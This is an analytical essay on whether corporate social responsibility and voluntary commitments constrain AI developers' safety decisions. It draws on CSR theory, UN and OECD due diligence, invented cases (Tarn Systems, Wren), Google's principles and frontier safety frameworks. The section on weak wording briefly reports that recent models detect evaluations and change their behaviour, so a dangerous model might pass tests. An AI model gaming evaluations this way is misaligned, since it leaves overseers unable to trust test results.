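# Corporate social responsibility as a basis for safety decisions in AI product development

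## Corporate social responsibility and the safety decisions it might constrain

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does for the sake of people other than its owners, beyond what the law requires. Business scholars have debated the idea since the 1950s, when the American economist Howard Bowen wrote a book on the responsibilities that society may reasonably expect businessmen to take on. Companies have since applied it to pollution, working conditions, supply chains and charity. Companies that build artificial intelligence now apply it to their products, and say that responsibility to society guides what they train, release, delay and withdraw. Checking that claim requires defining responsibility and what it means for responsibility to guide a decision, then examining particular decisions.

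### Responsibility, law and charity

*A renewed EU strategy 2011-14 for Corporate Social Responsibility* (2011) replaces the European Commission's 2001 definition of CSR, under which companies take up social and environmental concerns "on a voluntary basis", with "the responsibility of enterprises for their impacts on society". It treats obeying the law as a prerequisite and still describes CSR as action beyond legal obligations. The new definition is broader but less useful for judging a safety decision, because every company has impacts on society, including one that does nothing about them.

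Drawing the line at the law requires knowing what the law already demands of a product's maker. Negligence is legal fault for causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person sues after the event and has to show that the maker was careless and that this caused the injury. Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it took care, though the injured person still has to show the defect. A regulatory duty is an obligation set by a statute or regulator that applies before any harm occurs and carries a penalty. A company can breach one without hurting anybody, for instance by failing to file a safety report.

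The line between law and CSR is blurred in places. Courts decide what "reasonable care" means case by case, so negligence law may turn out to have required a test that a developer describes as voluntary. The line also moves over time. In *The Pyramid of Corporate Social Responsibility*, the management scholar Archie Carroll (1991) describes ethical expectations as constantly expanding the legal category, and points to the American environmental, civil rights and consumer movements, which preceded the statutes they led to. Publishing a safety plan, for example, is CSR until a legislature requires it, after which it is compliance.

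Philanthropy is easier to separate from safety decisions. A developer that pays for university research on AI safety, or gives schools free licences, spends money for other people's benefit without changing the risk of its own products. Carroll writes that communities would like firms to give but do not think a firm unethical for giving less than they hoped, whereas they expect firms to avoid harm. He also says that some firms feel socially responsible merely because they are good citizens in their community. This confusion is worth watching for when an AI company lists its donations and its safety work on the same page.

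Apart from legal compliance and charity, corporate social responsibility mostly consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that the law does not require. Among AI developers, the most elaborate of these are frontier safety frameworks, published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A company can also build responsibility into its legal form by becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected. How much this affects the company's decisions depends on who can enforce the directors' duty.

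### Friedman, Carroll and Freeman

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case against corporate social responsibility in *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits* (1970). He argues that a corporate executive is the employee of the owners and must run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who cuts pollution further than the law or the company's own interest requires is spending other people's money, which comes from stockholders if returns fall, customers if prices rise, and employees if wages drop. Friedman calls this a tax, which the executive both imposes and spends without having been elected. He adds that skill in running a company does not make anyone an expert on inflation, and that if an executive is too generous, the stockholders will sack him or the customers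 will leave. He makes exceptions for a sole proprietor, who may spend his own money as he likes, and for a corporation founded for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, whose managers owe their duty to that purpose.

Most of Friedman's examples, such as restraining inflation and hiring the long-term unemployed, fall outside the company's expertise. An AI developer deciding whether its own model is safe to release is working within its expertise and usually knows more about the model than any official does, so Friedman's doubt about executives' competence is much weaker here. His doubt about their legitimacy still applies, because no electorate chose the head of an AI company to decide how much risk the public should bear. But it applies to launching a model as much as to holding one back, since a launch can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. Friedman would leave the whole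 matter to government. He anticipates the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics, and answers that people who say so have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically. That answer is much weaker when companies hold most of the information that citizens would need in order to be persuaded.

Carroll, by contrast, arranges four responsibilities in a pyramid. The economic responsibility to be profitable is at the bottom, because without profit the others become moot. The next layers are, in order, the legal responsibility to obey the law, the ethical responsibility to do what is right and avoid harm even where no law requires it, and the philanthropic responsibility to contribute to the community. Carroll argues that a firm should fulfil all four at once. Carroll even claims Friedman as close to an ally, because Friedman's view that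 firms should pursue profit within the law and ethical custom accepts three of the four responsibilities and rejects only philanthropy.

Friedman writes of society's "basic rules", which suggests customs that are already settled. Carroll's ethical layer also includes emerging norms, which may set a higher standard than the law and whose legitimacy people still dispute. Expectations about AI safety are largely emerging norms, so Friedman and Carroll differ on the point where an AI developer needs guidance. Carroll's pyramid also doesn't help much when a launch would be profitable, lawful and dangerous. Carroll grants that the layers are in constant tension and asks managers to look at the pyramid as a whole. A manager could read the bottom layer, economic responsibility, as a reason to launch, because a bankrupt developer can't keep its promises.

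In *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited*, Edward Freeman (2004) looks back on the theory he had set out twenty years earlier in a book on business strategy. He defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, a company's pursuit of its purpose, including shareholders. The idea has older roots, but Freeman and his colleague James Emshoff developed it in the late 1970s for a training course at the telephone company AT&T, where they advised managers to have a plan for dealing with each stakeholder group. Freeman argues that managers should balance the groups' interests over time and keep them moving in broadly the same direction, and that a company that does this has little need for a separate CSR programme. He later softened this view. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Stakeholder Theory*, Freeman and Dmytriyev (2017) treat CSR as one part of a company's responsibilities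 to all its stakeholders and argue that business ethics needs both concepts, depending on the problem.

The stakeholder approach appeals in AI because it covers people who never bought the product, such as a pensioner who loses her savings to a scam that someone wrote with a chatbot. But it also covers nearly everyone else, and economists have long objected that a manager who must serve every group has no rule for trading one group's interest against another's, and can defend almost any decision. Balancing interests over time works tolerably for wages and prices, which a company can correct the next year, but badly for a launch whose damage nobody can undo. Carroll suggests sorting stakeholders' claims by legitimacy and power, and notes that thousands of small investors have little power until they organise, while large funds have a great deal. With an unsafe model, the people likely to be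 hurt have a strong claim but hardly any power, while big investors and customers have a lot.

### The decisions in an AI product's life

These arguments are about companies in general. A safety decision is a specific choice that changes an AI product's risk of harm, namely whether to train, release, restrict, delay, change or withdraw it. Titles and committees differ between developers, but the usual pattern is roughly as follows.

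| Decision | What the company chooses | Who usually takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Whether to build a more capable model, and at what scale | The chief executive and the head of research, because the run commits so much of the computing budget |
| Setting release tests | Which dangers to test for, and what result would block a release | Safety researchers draft the tests; senior executives approve them |
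| Choosing safeguards | How the model refuses dangerous requests, which filters screen its input and output, how staff monitor for misuse | Safety and product engineers, within a budget that executives set |
| Launching | Whether and when to put the model in customers' hands | The chief executive or a few senior executives, sometimes after advice from a safety committee or review by the board |
| Limiting access | Who may use the model, and which of its capabilities | Product, policy and legal managers; executives for the most dangerous capabilities |
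| Delaying | Whether to hold back a planned release, and until when | The executives who would otherwise approve the launch, often on a warning from safety staff |
| Withdrawing | Whether to take a released model or feature out of service | The chief executive with the company's lawyers, often under outside pressure |

The person who makes a safety promise often does not make the decisions it is meant to constrain. A chief executive may announce a framework, for example, while an engineer with a deadline decides how sensitive a filter should be. A sensitive filter annoys paying customers by blocking harmless requests. The promise cannot affect the filter unless someone turns it into an instruction that reaches the engineer.

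Some of these decisions also cost far more than others. Adding a test may take a few researchers a few weeks, while postponing the company's main model can cost revenue every week and let a rival release first. A developer can therefore keep its cheap promises for years without anyone learning how it would treat an expensive one. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people have copies and will go on using them. Because the company can't withdraw such a model, it has to be more cautious in deciding whether to release it.

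### What counts as constraining

A commitment constrains a company only if it leads to a decision the company would not have made on commercial grounds alone. This follows Friedman's principle that an executive exercises a distinct social responsibility "only if he spends the money in a different way" than the stockholders, customers or employees would have spent it. He thought that much of what companies called responsibility failed this test and was a "cloak" for self-interest. His example is a large employer in a small town that pays for local amenities and describes the spending as a social duty, though it may also help the company attract good workers and reduce losses from pilferage and sabotage.

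An older approach looks at motive. Carroll quotes the management writer Keith Davis, who in 1960 defined social responsibility as decisions businessmen take for reasons at least partly beyond the firm's direct economic or technical interest. But outsiders can rarely establish an executive's reasons, and most executives have several. It is also hard to establish what the company would otherwise have done, but budgets, launch plans and contracts provide some evidence.

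In an invented case, Tarn Systems plans to launch a medical assistant in March. Its published policy forbids the release of any model that fails a test on drug dosages. In February the model fails, Tarn postpones the launch to June, and the chief executive credits the company's commitment to patients. The decision is safe and follows the policy, but Tarn would have waited without the policy, because its only customer, a hospital chain, had seen the wrong dosages in a trial and had already refused to take the product before June. If the hospital chain had instead wanted the product in March and would otherwise have signed with a rival, and Tarn had still waited and lost the contract, there would be good reason to think that the policy caused the delay. Even then, one would want to rule out fear of a negligence claim, since a company that waits to avoid paying damages is acting on commercial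 grounds because of the law.

In the first version, Tarn's conduct matched its policy perfectly, so there was no hypocrisy and no decoupling, which is a gap between the policy a company announces and what it does. The separate problem is that the policy never conflicted with anything Tarn wanted to do. Patients were just as safe, but their safety is very little evidence of what Tarn will do when a customer is less careful.

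The test can also miss some constraints. A commitment may change a decision without reversing it, as when a company launches on the planned date but with a stricter filter. Some of the strongest effects may never be visible, because staff who know the policy do not propose products that would break it. Counting public sacrifices will therefore understate the effect of commitments, though probably by less than counting safe decisions would overstate it, because companies have good reason to publicise safe decisions and attribute them to their principles.

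An auditor independent of Tarn can establish whether the company ran its dosage test and abided by the result. To find out whether the policy made any difference, the auditor would also need to see the hospital chain's letter and the launch plan from before the model failed.

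## What the general responsibility frameworks ask of an AI developer

International bodies set standards of responsible conduct for companies of every kind long before AI companies wrote safety policies. The most relevant to an AI developer are ISO 26000, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, and the standards for sustainability reporting. None of them gives an outsider the power to block a launch, though some come closer than others.

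### Who checks, and what follows a breach

*Guidance on social responsibility* (2010), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as ISO 26000, covers subjects from labour practices to consumer protection and encourages organisations to go beyond what the law requires. But it contains no requirements, so a company cannot breach it. ISO calls any certificate a misuse of the document and says that nobody should base a legal action or complaint on it. A developer that claims to follow ISO 26000 has therefore given its customers nothing they can check. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard for managing AI, but they examine the company's processes for handling risk, and a company with good processes can still decide to sell a risky product.

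Under the Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company, whatever its size, should avoid causing or contributing to harm to human rights and should deal with such harm when it occurs. The rights a chatbot could affect include life, health and privacy. Each company should adopt a public policy that its most senior people approve, set up a way to remedy harm, and carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out whom its business might hurt and acting on what it finds. Ordinary corporate due diligence looks for risks to the company, and a company may combine the two processes only if it also covers risks to other people. Nobody routinely checks whether companies do these things. A UN working group promotes the principles and sometimes writes to companies about alleged abuses, but it can't penalise them.

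The Guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are recommendations from governments to companies. The OECD (2026) has added detailed due diligence guidance for companies that supply data, computing power or capital for AI, those that build and run AI systems, and those that use them. Both documents are voluntary, but each government that adheres to the Guidelines has to run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes them and hears complaints. A trade union, a charity or an injured person can file one. If the office decides that the complaint deserves a closer look, it offers to mediate. If the company refuses or the talks fail, the office publishes a statement, which may criticise the company and recommend changes. The office can't award damages, impose a fine or order a product off the market. Some governments impose a modest penalty. Canada, for example,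 may withdraw its trade support from a company that won't take part in good faith.

Contact points have criticised companies' due diligence in various cases, according to TeachBHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence*, a teaching note for business and law schools. In an early technology case, Privacy International and other campaign groups complained to the British contact point in 2013 about Gamma International, a surveillance software seller they accused of supplying Bahrain. Two years later the contact point reported that it could not confirm the sale, but it found that Gamma's approach to human rights fell short of the Guidelines and recommended changes. A public finding like this can embarrass a company and help its critics, but two years is a long time to wait for users of an AI product that changes every few months.

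Sustainability reporting standards set out what a company should disclose. The Global Reporting Initiative asks for a company's effects on people and the environment, and companies mostly use its standards by choice. The International Sustainability Standards Board asks for whatever could affect the company's own prospects, and its standards bind companies only where governments adopt them. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards require both, and EU law obliges large companies to use them and have an auditor check the result. This regulatory duty covers only reporting, so a company could truthfully disclose that its chatbot harms teenagers, keep selling it, and still comply. The standards' categories also predate AI and fit it poorly. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2026), a non-profit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental conduct, notes that these standards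 do not yet clearly recognise AI as a cause of workforce change that companies should disclose.

### Launching a companion chatbot for teenagers

The UN and OECD frameworks are the most demanding, because their due diligence covers a company's decisions as well as what it publishes. Wren, an invented company, sells adults a companion chatbot, which plays a friend or romantic partner and remembers what the user tells it. Wren wants to start admitting users aged 13 and over in September, before a rival does, and has publicly committed to both frameworks.

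Wren should first identify who could get hurt. The UN wants companies to do this before major decisions, such as a product launch. Wren should draw on expert advice, consult the people it might affect, and pay special attention to vulnerable groups. The OECD lists companionship, particularly for minors, among the uses that existing frameworks treat as potentially high-risk, so even a short screening questionnaire should send this product to a full assessment. Wren should then rank the dangers by likelihood and by severity, which depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether it can be undone. The OECD's example of a harm that is hard to undo is a chatbot that recommends self-harm to a user. By now Wren should know that it has a serious problem, but nothing yet obliges it to wait. Teenagers, parents and psychologists can object during the consultation, and Wren should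 respond in good faith, but they have no veto.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for stronger text, was disappointed that the guidance does not identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment. The OECD says it stayed neutral about particular risks so that the guidance would not go out of date. The omission makes little difference to Wren, whose product is on the list, but a company with a newer kind of product has to identify the danger itself.

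Prevention is the step that could stop the launch. Under the UN principles, a company that may cause harm should "take the necessary steps to cease or prevent the impact". Wren may launch with filters and parental controls if they can prevent the harm. Otherwise, the necessary step is to keep teenagers out. The OECD is more specific and more lenient. It tells companies to cease development and deployment where significant harm is imminent or severe harm is occurring, until they can manage the risk. But it also says due diligence is a standard of improvement, not perfection, and suggests weighing a precaution against the benefits of deploying the system.

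Suppose that Wren's engineers add a filter, and that in tests with adults posing as 14-year-olds the chatbot still encourages self-harm in one conversation in 10,000. The product manager calls this a remote risk that Wren can reduce after launch. But if 200,000 teenagers each have ten conversations a week, it will happen about 200 times a week, which a safety engineer could reasonably call imminent. Either of them could cite the OECD, which recommends that companies set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate and write a response plan before deployment, but lets each company choose the thresholds and decide how binding the plan is. Wren will probably stop the launch only if it decided before the test what result would require stopping, and gave somebody the authority to insist on it.

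Wren's responsibility would be weaker if it only licensed its model to another company that ran the teenage service. The OECD distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing substantially to it, and being linked to it through a business relationship. In one of its scenarios, a company that sells workplace surveillance software to a customer with a record of union busting contributes to the resulting harm. The seller has not contributed if an academic institution gets the same software for a study and then uses it to monitor its own staff without their consent. On that reasoning, Wren would contribute if it licensed the model, without adequate safeguards, to an app maker known for marketing to children. It probably would not if the customer had credibly promised an adults-only service. If Wren were only linked to the harm, it should use its leverage, through contract terms or the threat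 of withdrawing support, and end the relationship as a last resort.

After a launch, Wren should track whether its safeguards work, using its own figures and feedback from teenagers and parents. The results can send Wren back to the previous step. Once the figures show severe harm, Wren can no longer argue about whether the harm is "imminent", and the OECD wants a high bar for putting a suspended system back into service. Tracking could therefore lead Wren to withdraw the chatbot, though only after somebody has been hurt. Whether it does also depends on what Wren measures. If a companion app earns more the longer people talk to it, and the team's bonuses rise with time spent, the team has little reason to look for teenagers who talk to it all night. The UN anticipates this problem and asks companies to bring their performance incentives into line with their human rights policy.

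The UN expects only a report for the communication step. Because the risks are severe, the report should be formal and give outsiders enough information to judge how well Wren responded. The UN allows for commercial confidentiality and sets no deadline, so Wren could publish its assessment after the launch. It also says that independent verification can make a report more credible, but does not require it. An alarming report may bring pressure from parents or investors, but Wren can complete this step without changing the product.

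The last step is remedy for people Wren has already harmed. The OECD lists compensation, medical and psychological care, apologies and guarantees against repetition, which can include shutting the system down. None of these can undo a child's death, and if Wren refuses to pay, the family will have to sue, as some families have already done over chatbots.

### Companies' own principles and ethics boards

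AI companies have also written their own principles, which preceded the frontier safety frameworks that some now publish. Google's are the best known. In the spring of 2018, thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published its AI principles. The principles set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and ruled out four kinds of application: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

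In February 2025 Google published a shorter version of its AI Principles without the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

Most people can tell whether a missile guidance system is a weapon, so a ban on weapons leaves a company little room to argue. "Overall harm" is a matter of judgement. The 2018 text let Google go ahead where it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and the 2025 text contains a very similar test. Wren's chatbot would fare about the same under both, because the company would weigh the comfort of lonely teenagers against the danger to them, and nobody else would check its judgement. The revision loosened a constraint on military and surveillance contracts but changed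 little for consumer products.

Some companies also appoint an ethics board to advise them. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight members, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council a little over a week after announcing it. We can't learn from the council whether outside advisers improve decisions, because it never reviewed a product, but it shows how quickly a company can dissolve a board that exists only at its discretion.

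Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is a better test. In 2019 its AI ethics board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 most of the board advised against a trial of drones that carry Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine members resigned, and the company paused the project. The board had no veto, and its members' public resignations seem to have achieved what their advice had not, though each member could resign only once.

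### Ethics washing

Critics call much of this ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that companies adopt ethical language to look responsible and to persuade governments that regulation is unnecessary. Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) made an early version of this argument and proposed tests of whether an ethical commitment is serious, including independent oversight, transparent decisions and a stable list of standards. Google's principles did badly on independent oversight, and since 2025 they have also done badly on stability. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar charge against the European Commission's expert group on AI, of which he was a member. He had helped to draft "red lines" on matters such as lethal autonomous weapons, and complained that the group had softened them into "critical concerns".

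A company's lobbying is a practical test of the charge. The UN asks companies to keep their lobbying consistent with their human rights policy. If a company publishes safety principles and then lobbies against a law that would make them binding, the critics have a good case. The company may sincerely think a particular bill is badly drafted, so it also matters whether it ever supports a bill that would make its principles binding.

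Defenders reply that principles give staff something to appeal to. A manager can easily brush off an engineer who objects on grounds of conscience, but has to give an explanation to one who quotes the company's published policy. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. The missing certifications might well have been enough on their own, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the principles constrained anything, for the same reason that Tarn's delay was.

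In 2024 about 200 staff at Google DeepMind signed a letter arguing that military contracts conflicted with Google's AI principles, an argument they could make only because the principles existed. Google kept the contracts, and in February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons from the principles. So staff can appeal to a principle only as long as the company keeps it. Journalists and employees notice when a company removes one, but Google evidently decided that the change was worth the criticism. Even so, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) warns against treating all talk of ethics as public relations, because critics also use moral arguments against companies.

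### What the benchmarks find

Outsiders can partly check whether companies carry out the first step of due diligence. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* gives figures for 200 large technology companies. Of these, 77 publish AI principles, 41 include respect for human rights in them, and 24 explain how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had comprehensively assessed how its AI affects human rights.

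The count of zero may understate how many companies assess the human rights effects of their AI, because a company that did a thorough assessment and kept it confidential would score the same as one that did nothing. Under the criteria, which are reproduced on WikiRate, a site that publishes data on companies, a company has to disclose what its assessment covered, whom the AI could affect and what the risks are. It also has to demonstrate that it consults those people and monitors the effects throughout the system's life. The World Benchmarking Alliance has tightened these criteria, and the fall to zero probably reflects the harder test. In September 2024 it counted 184 companies that did not disclose how they assess the human rights effects of their AI, which suggests that about 16 disclosed something. The alliance says that one assessment, which Microsoft commissioned on technology it licenses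 to law enforcement, comes close to passing.

A larger study with looser criteria found better results, though still poor ones. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation studied nearly 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, and Thomson Reuters reports that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments and that fewer than one in ten conduct ethical or human rights assessments. These figures also come from public information, so some companies may do more than they disclose. Technology companies may not be unusual in assessing so little. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) reports the alliance's finding that, among 2,000 of the world's most influential companies, fewer than 10% assess human rights risks in their supply chains.

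Investors have had some success in getting companies to publish principles. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes a coalition it convened, whose investor members now manage $11.3 trillion. From 2022 they approached 44 technology companies that had no public AI principles, and within a year and a half 19 had published some. Some companies acknowledged that the coalition had caused or hastened their decision, but it can't take credit for all 19, because other companies were publishing principles at the time without being prompted. Since 2024 the investors have asked how companies put their principles into practice, and have learned much less. The largest American cloud companies, whose computers run much of the world's AI, have mostly avoided talking to them.

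## How to read an AI company's safety commitment

Google's old ban on weapons was one line long, but a frontier safety framework often runs to twenty pages, and a reader can finish it without knowing whether it would ever stop a launch. Five questions help the reader find out.

1. What event triggers the commitment?
2. What must the company then do?
3. Who decides that the event has happened, and that the response is good enough?
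4. Who can change the text, and how fast?
5. Who outside the company can check?

The list leaves out penalties because a company that breaks a voluntary commitment usually faces only bad publicity, which is a serious weakness. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) holds that accountability requires outsiders who can observe a company's conduct and a body that can make the company justify it and impose consequences. He compares six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software to the approval of medical devices, and describes the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as the weakest design. This is one analyst's judgement, but few people would dispute it.

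### What weak wording looks like

Suppose Tarn Systems, a fictional maker of a medical assistant, has a policy against releasing any model that fails a test on drug dosages. Anyone with the test results can tell whether the rule applies. If Tarn had instead promised to act "if we determine that a model poses significant clinical risk", it could see the same bad results and decline to make that determination. Words like "significant", "severe" and "meaningful" are hard to avoid in this field, but each of them leaves the company to judge whether its own promise applies. A fixed test is better, but the company may have chosen an easy one. Rost also points out that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so a dangerous model might pass.

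In the part of a commitment that says what the company will do, the verb matters most. A company that writes "we will not release the model until it passes" has committed itself to holding the model back. One that writes "we will aim to" or "make a significant effort to" has committed itself only to trying, and outsiders can rarely prove that it didn't try. The weakness of a promise to follow a process is harder to spot. If a company undertakes to "conduct a thorough review" after a failed test, it can hold the review and launch the model the next day without breaking its word. An "unless" or "until" later in the text can also limit the commitment.

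Companies that are vague about who decides tend to use the passive voice, as in "a determination will be made". A commitment that names the job of the person deciding is better. If that person is the chief executive, readers at least know whom to blame, but the decision belongs to someone with strong reasons to launch. A veto is a stronger safeguard when the pay and position of the person holding it don't depend on the launch.

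METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve developer frameworks in existence in December 2025. Its report, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that all of them allow for updates. Some such provision is sensible, since in 2023 most language models could only chat, and today they write and run code. The important details are who has to approve a change and how much notice the public gets. If a company can raise a threshold on the day its model crosses it, the public learns little from the framework beyond the company's present intentions.

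A company could keep a promise to "seek external input" by briefly consulting one sympathetic academic. In a useful commitment, the company specifies who picks the reviewer, what the reviewer may see and publish, and whether the review happens before or after launch.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In the first version, Anthropic also committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

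Under the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the company had already put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Applying the thresholds still required judgement, but the resulting action was clear. A footnote allowed one exception. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, provided that it publicly admitted the overall risk.

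Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, gives the company much more room than before to proceed without meeting the strictest safety requirements. For each dangerous capability, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another. The demanding requirements, such as a strong argument that not even a top-tier state could use the model to cause a catastrophe, are in the industry column, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show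 that it has contained the catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic has to match them.

If Anthropic and one careless rival both have highly capable models, neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all safe. Anthropic would not have to wait, but it would have to publish an analysis of the competition, explain what it had done to encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members elect some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. Waiting would hurt Anthropic most when a careless rival is close behind, so the promise to delay doesn't apply when Anthropic would be most tempted to break it.

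Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the government action Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt had not come. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The policy institute RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thinks achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

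These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. This may well be true, but every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, nobody stops. The argument also depends on Anthropic's own estimates of how careless its rivals are and how far behind, and those estimates affect its revenue.

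Critics focus on the lost promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly decisions, including a delay to a model called Mythos and very strict filters on biology. Both can be right, because Calvin is describing the text and Amodei is describing conduct. A company may do more than it has promised, but then its promise doesn't help readers predict what it will do next time. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as every other company is.

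Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to carry out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it. The board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards, unless the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies already pose. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a commentary written while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

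The text of a commitment can change quickly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The version history on its website shows four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Some changes tightened the policy. Version 3.2, for example, allowed the Trust to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Others loosened it, or arguably did. Version 3.1 clarified that the threshold for automated research requires AI to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not just the productivity of researchers. This is probably harder to reach than doubling productivity, because progress also depends on computing power.

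Two older changes were more awkward. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy set the interval at six months. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed work, which is plausible. In May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic published both changes, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report, so an attentive reader can follow what happened. However, publishing a change does not mean the company needed anyone's permission to make it.

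The threshold for automated research became the first major test of the new version of the policy in November 2026. On 2 November, Anthropic warned in a document for investors that it might soon reach the threshold. It had not yet found that any current model exceeded the threshold and was considering another update to the policy, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. By 10 November, Anthropic had revised the filing to treat the threshold as met. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, describes the change as a reassessment of risk and not necessarily the result of a recent breakthrough.

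A vague threshold let Anthropic act cautiously here, without waiting for proof, but the action was mild. Under the 2025 edition, such a finding would have barred Anthropic from deploying the model without the safeguards prescribed for that level. Under version 3, Anthropic has to pursue its own plans, which include keeping central logs of all its critical development work, researching ambitious security measures, and testing its models for dangerous goals. It has to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are all demonstrably safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing the same way and concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

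Anthropic's policy is more specific about outside checks than about pausing. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, see a nearly complete version of its Risk Report, and may publish their criticisms. However, Anthropic must commission a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need. It gives reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for their comments within 30 days, so a review may well appear after the decision. A separate annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". The company has also gone beyond the policy. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) reports that six outside researchers now have the same access to its internal systems as employees.

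Some of the most precise wording in Anthropic's policy is in a part that the company says is not binding. That part, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways round its weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic says that it finished in October 2026. The goal had a date, a measure and a comparison, which is more than most binding commitments have, but nobody outside the company had to confirm the grade.

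### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and to apply safeguards to a Critical model even during development. Since Anthropic rewrote its commitment, OpenAI's has been the firmer of the two, although OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

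OpenAI's trigger for biological weapons is met if a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents OpenAI from arguing that its model adds little because other chatbots already give the same help.

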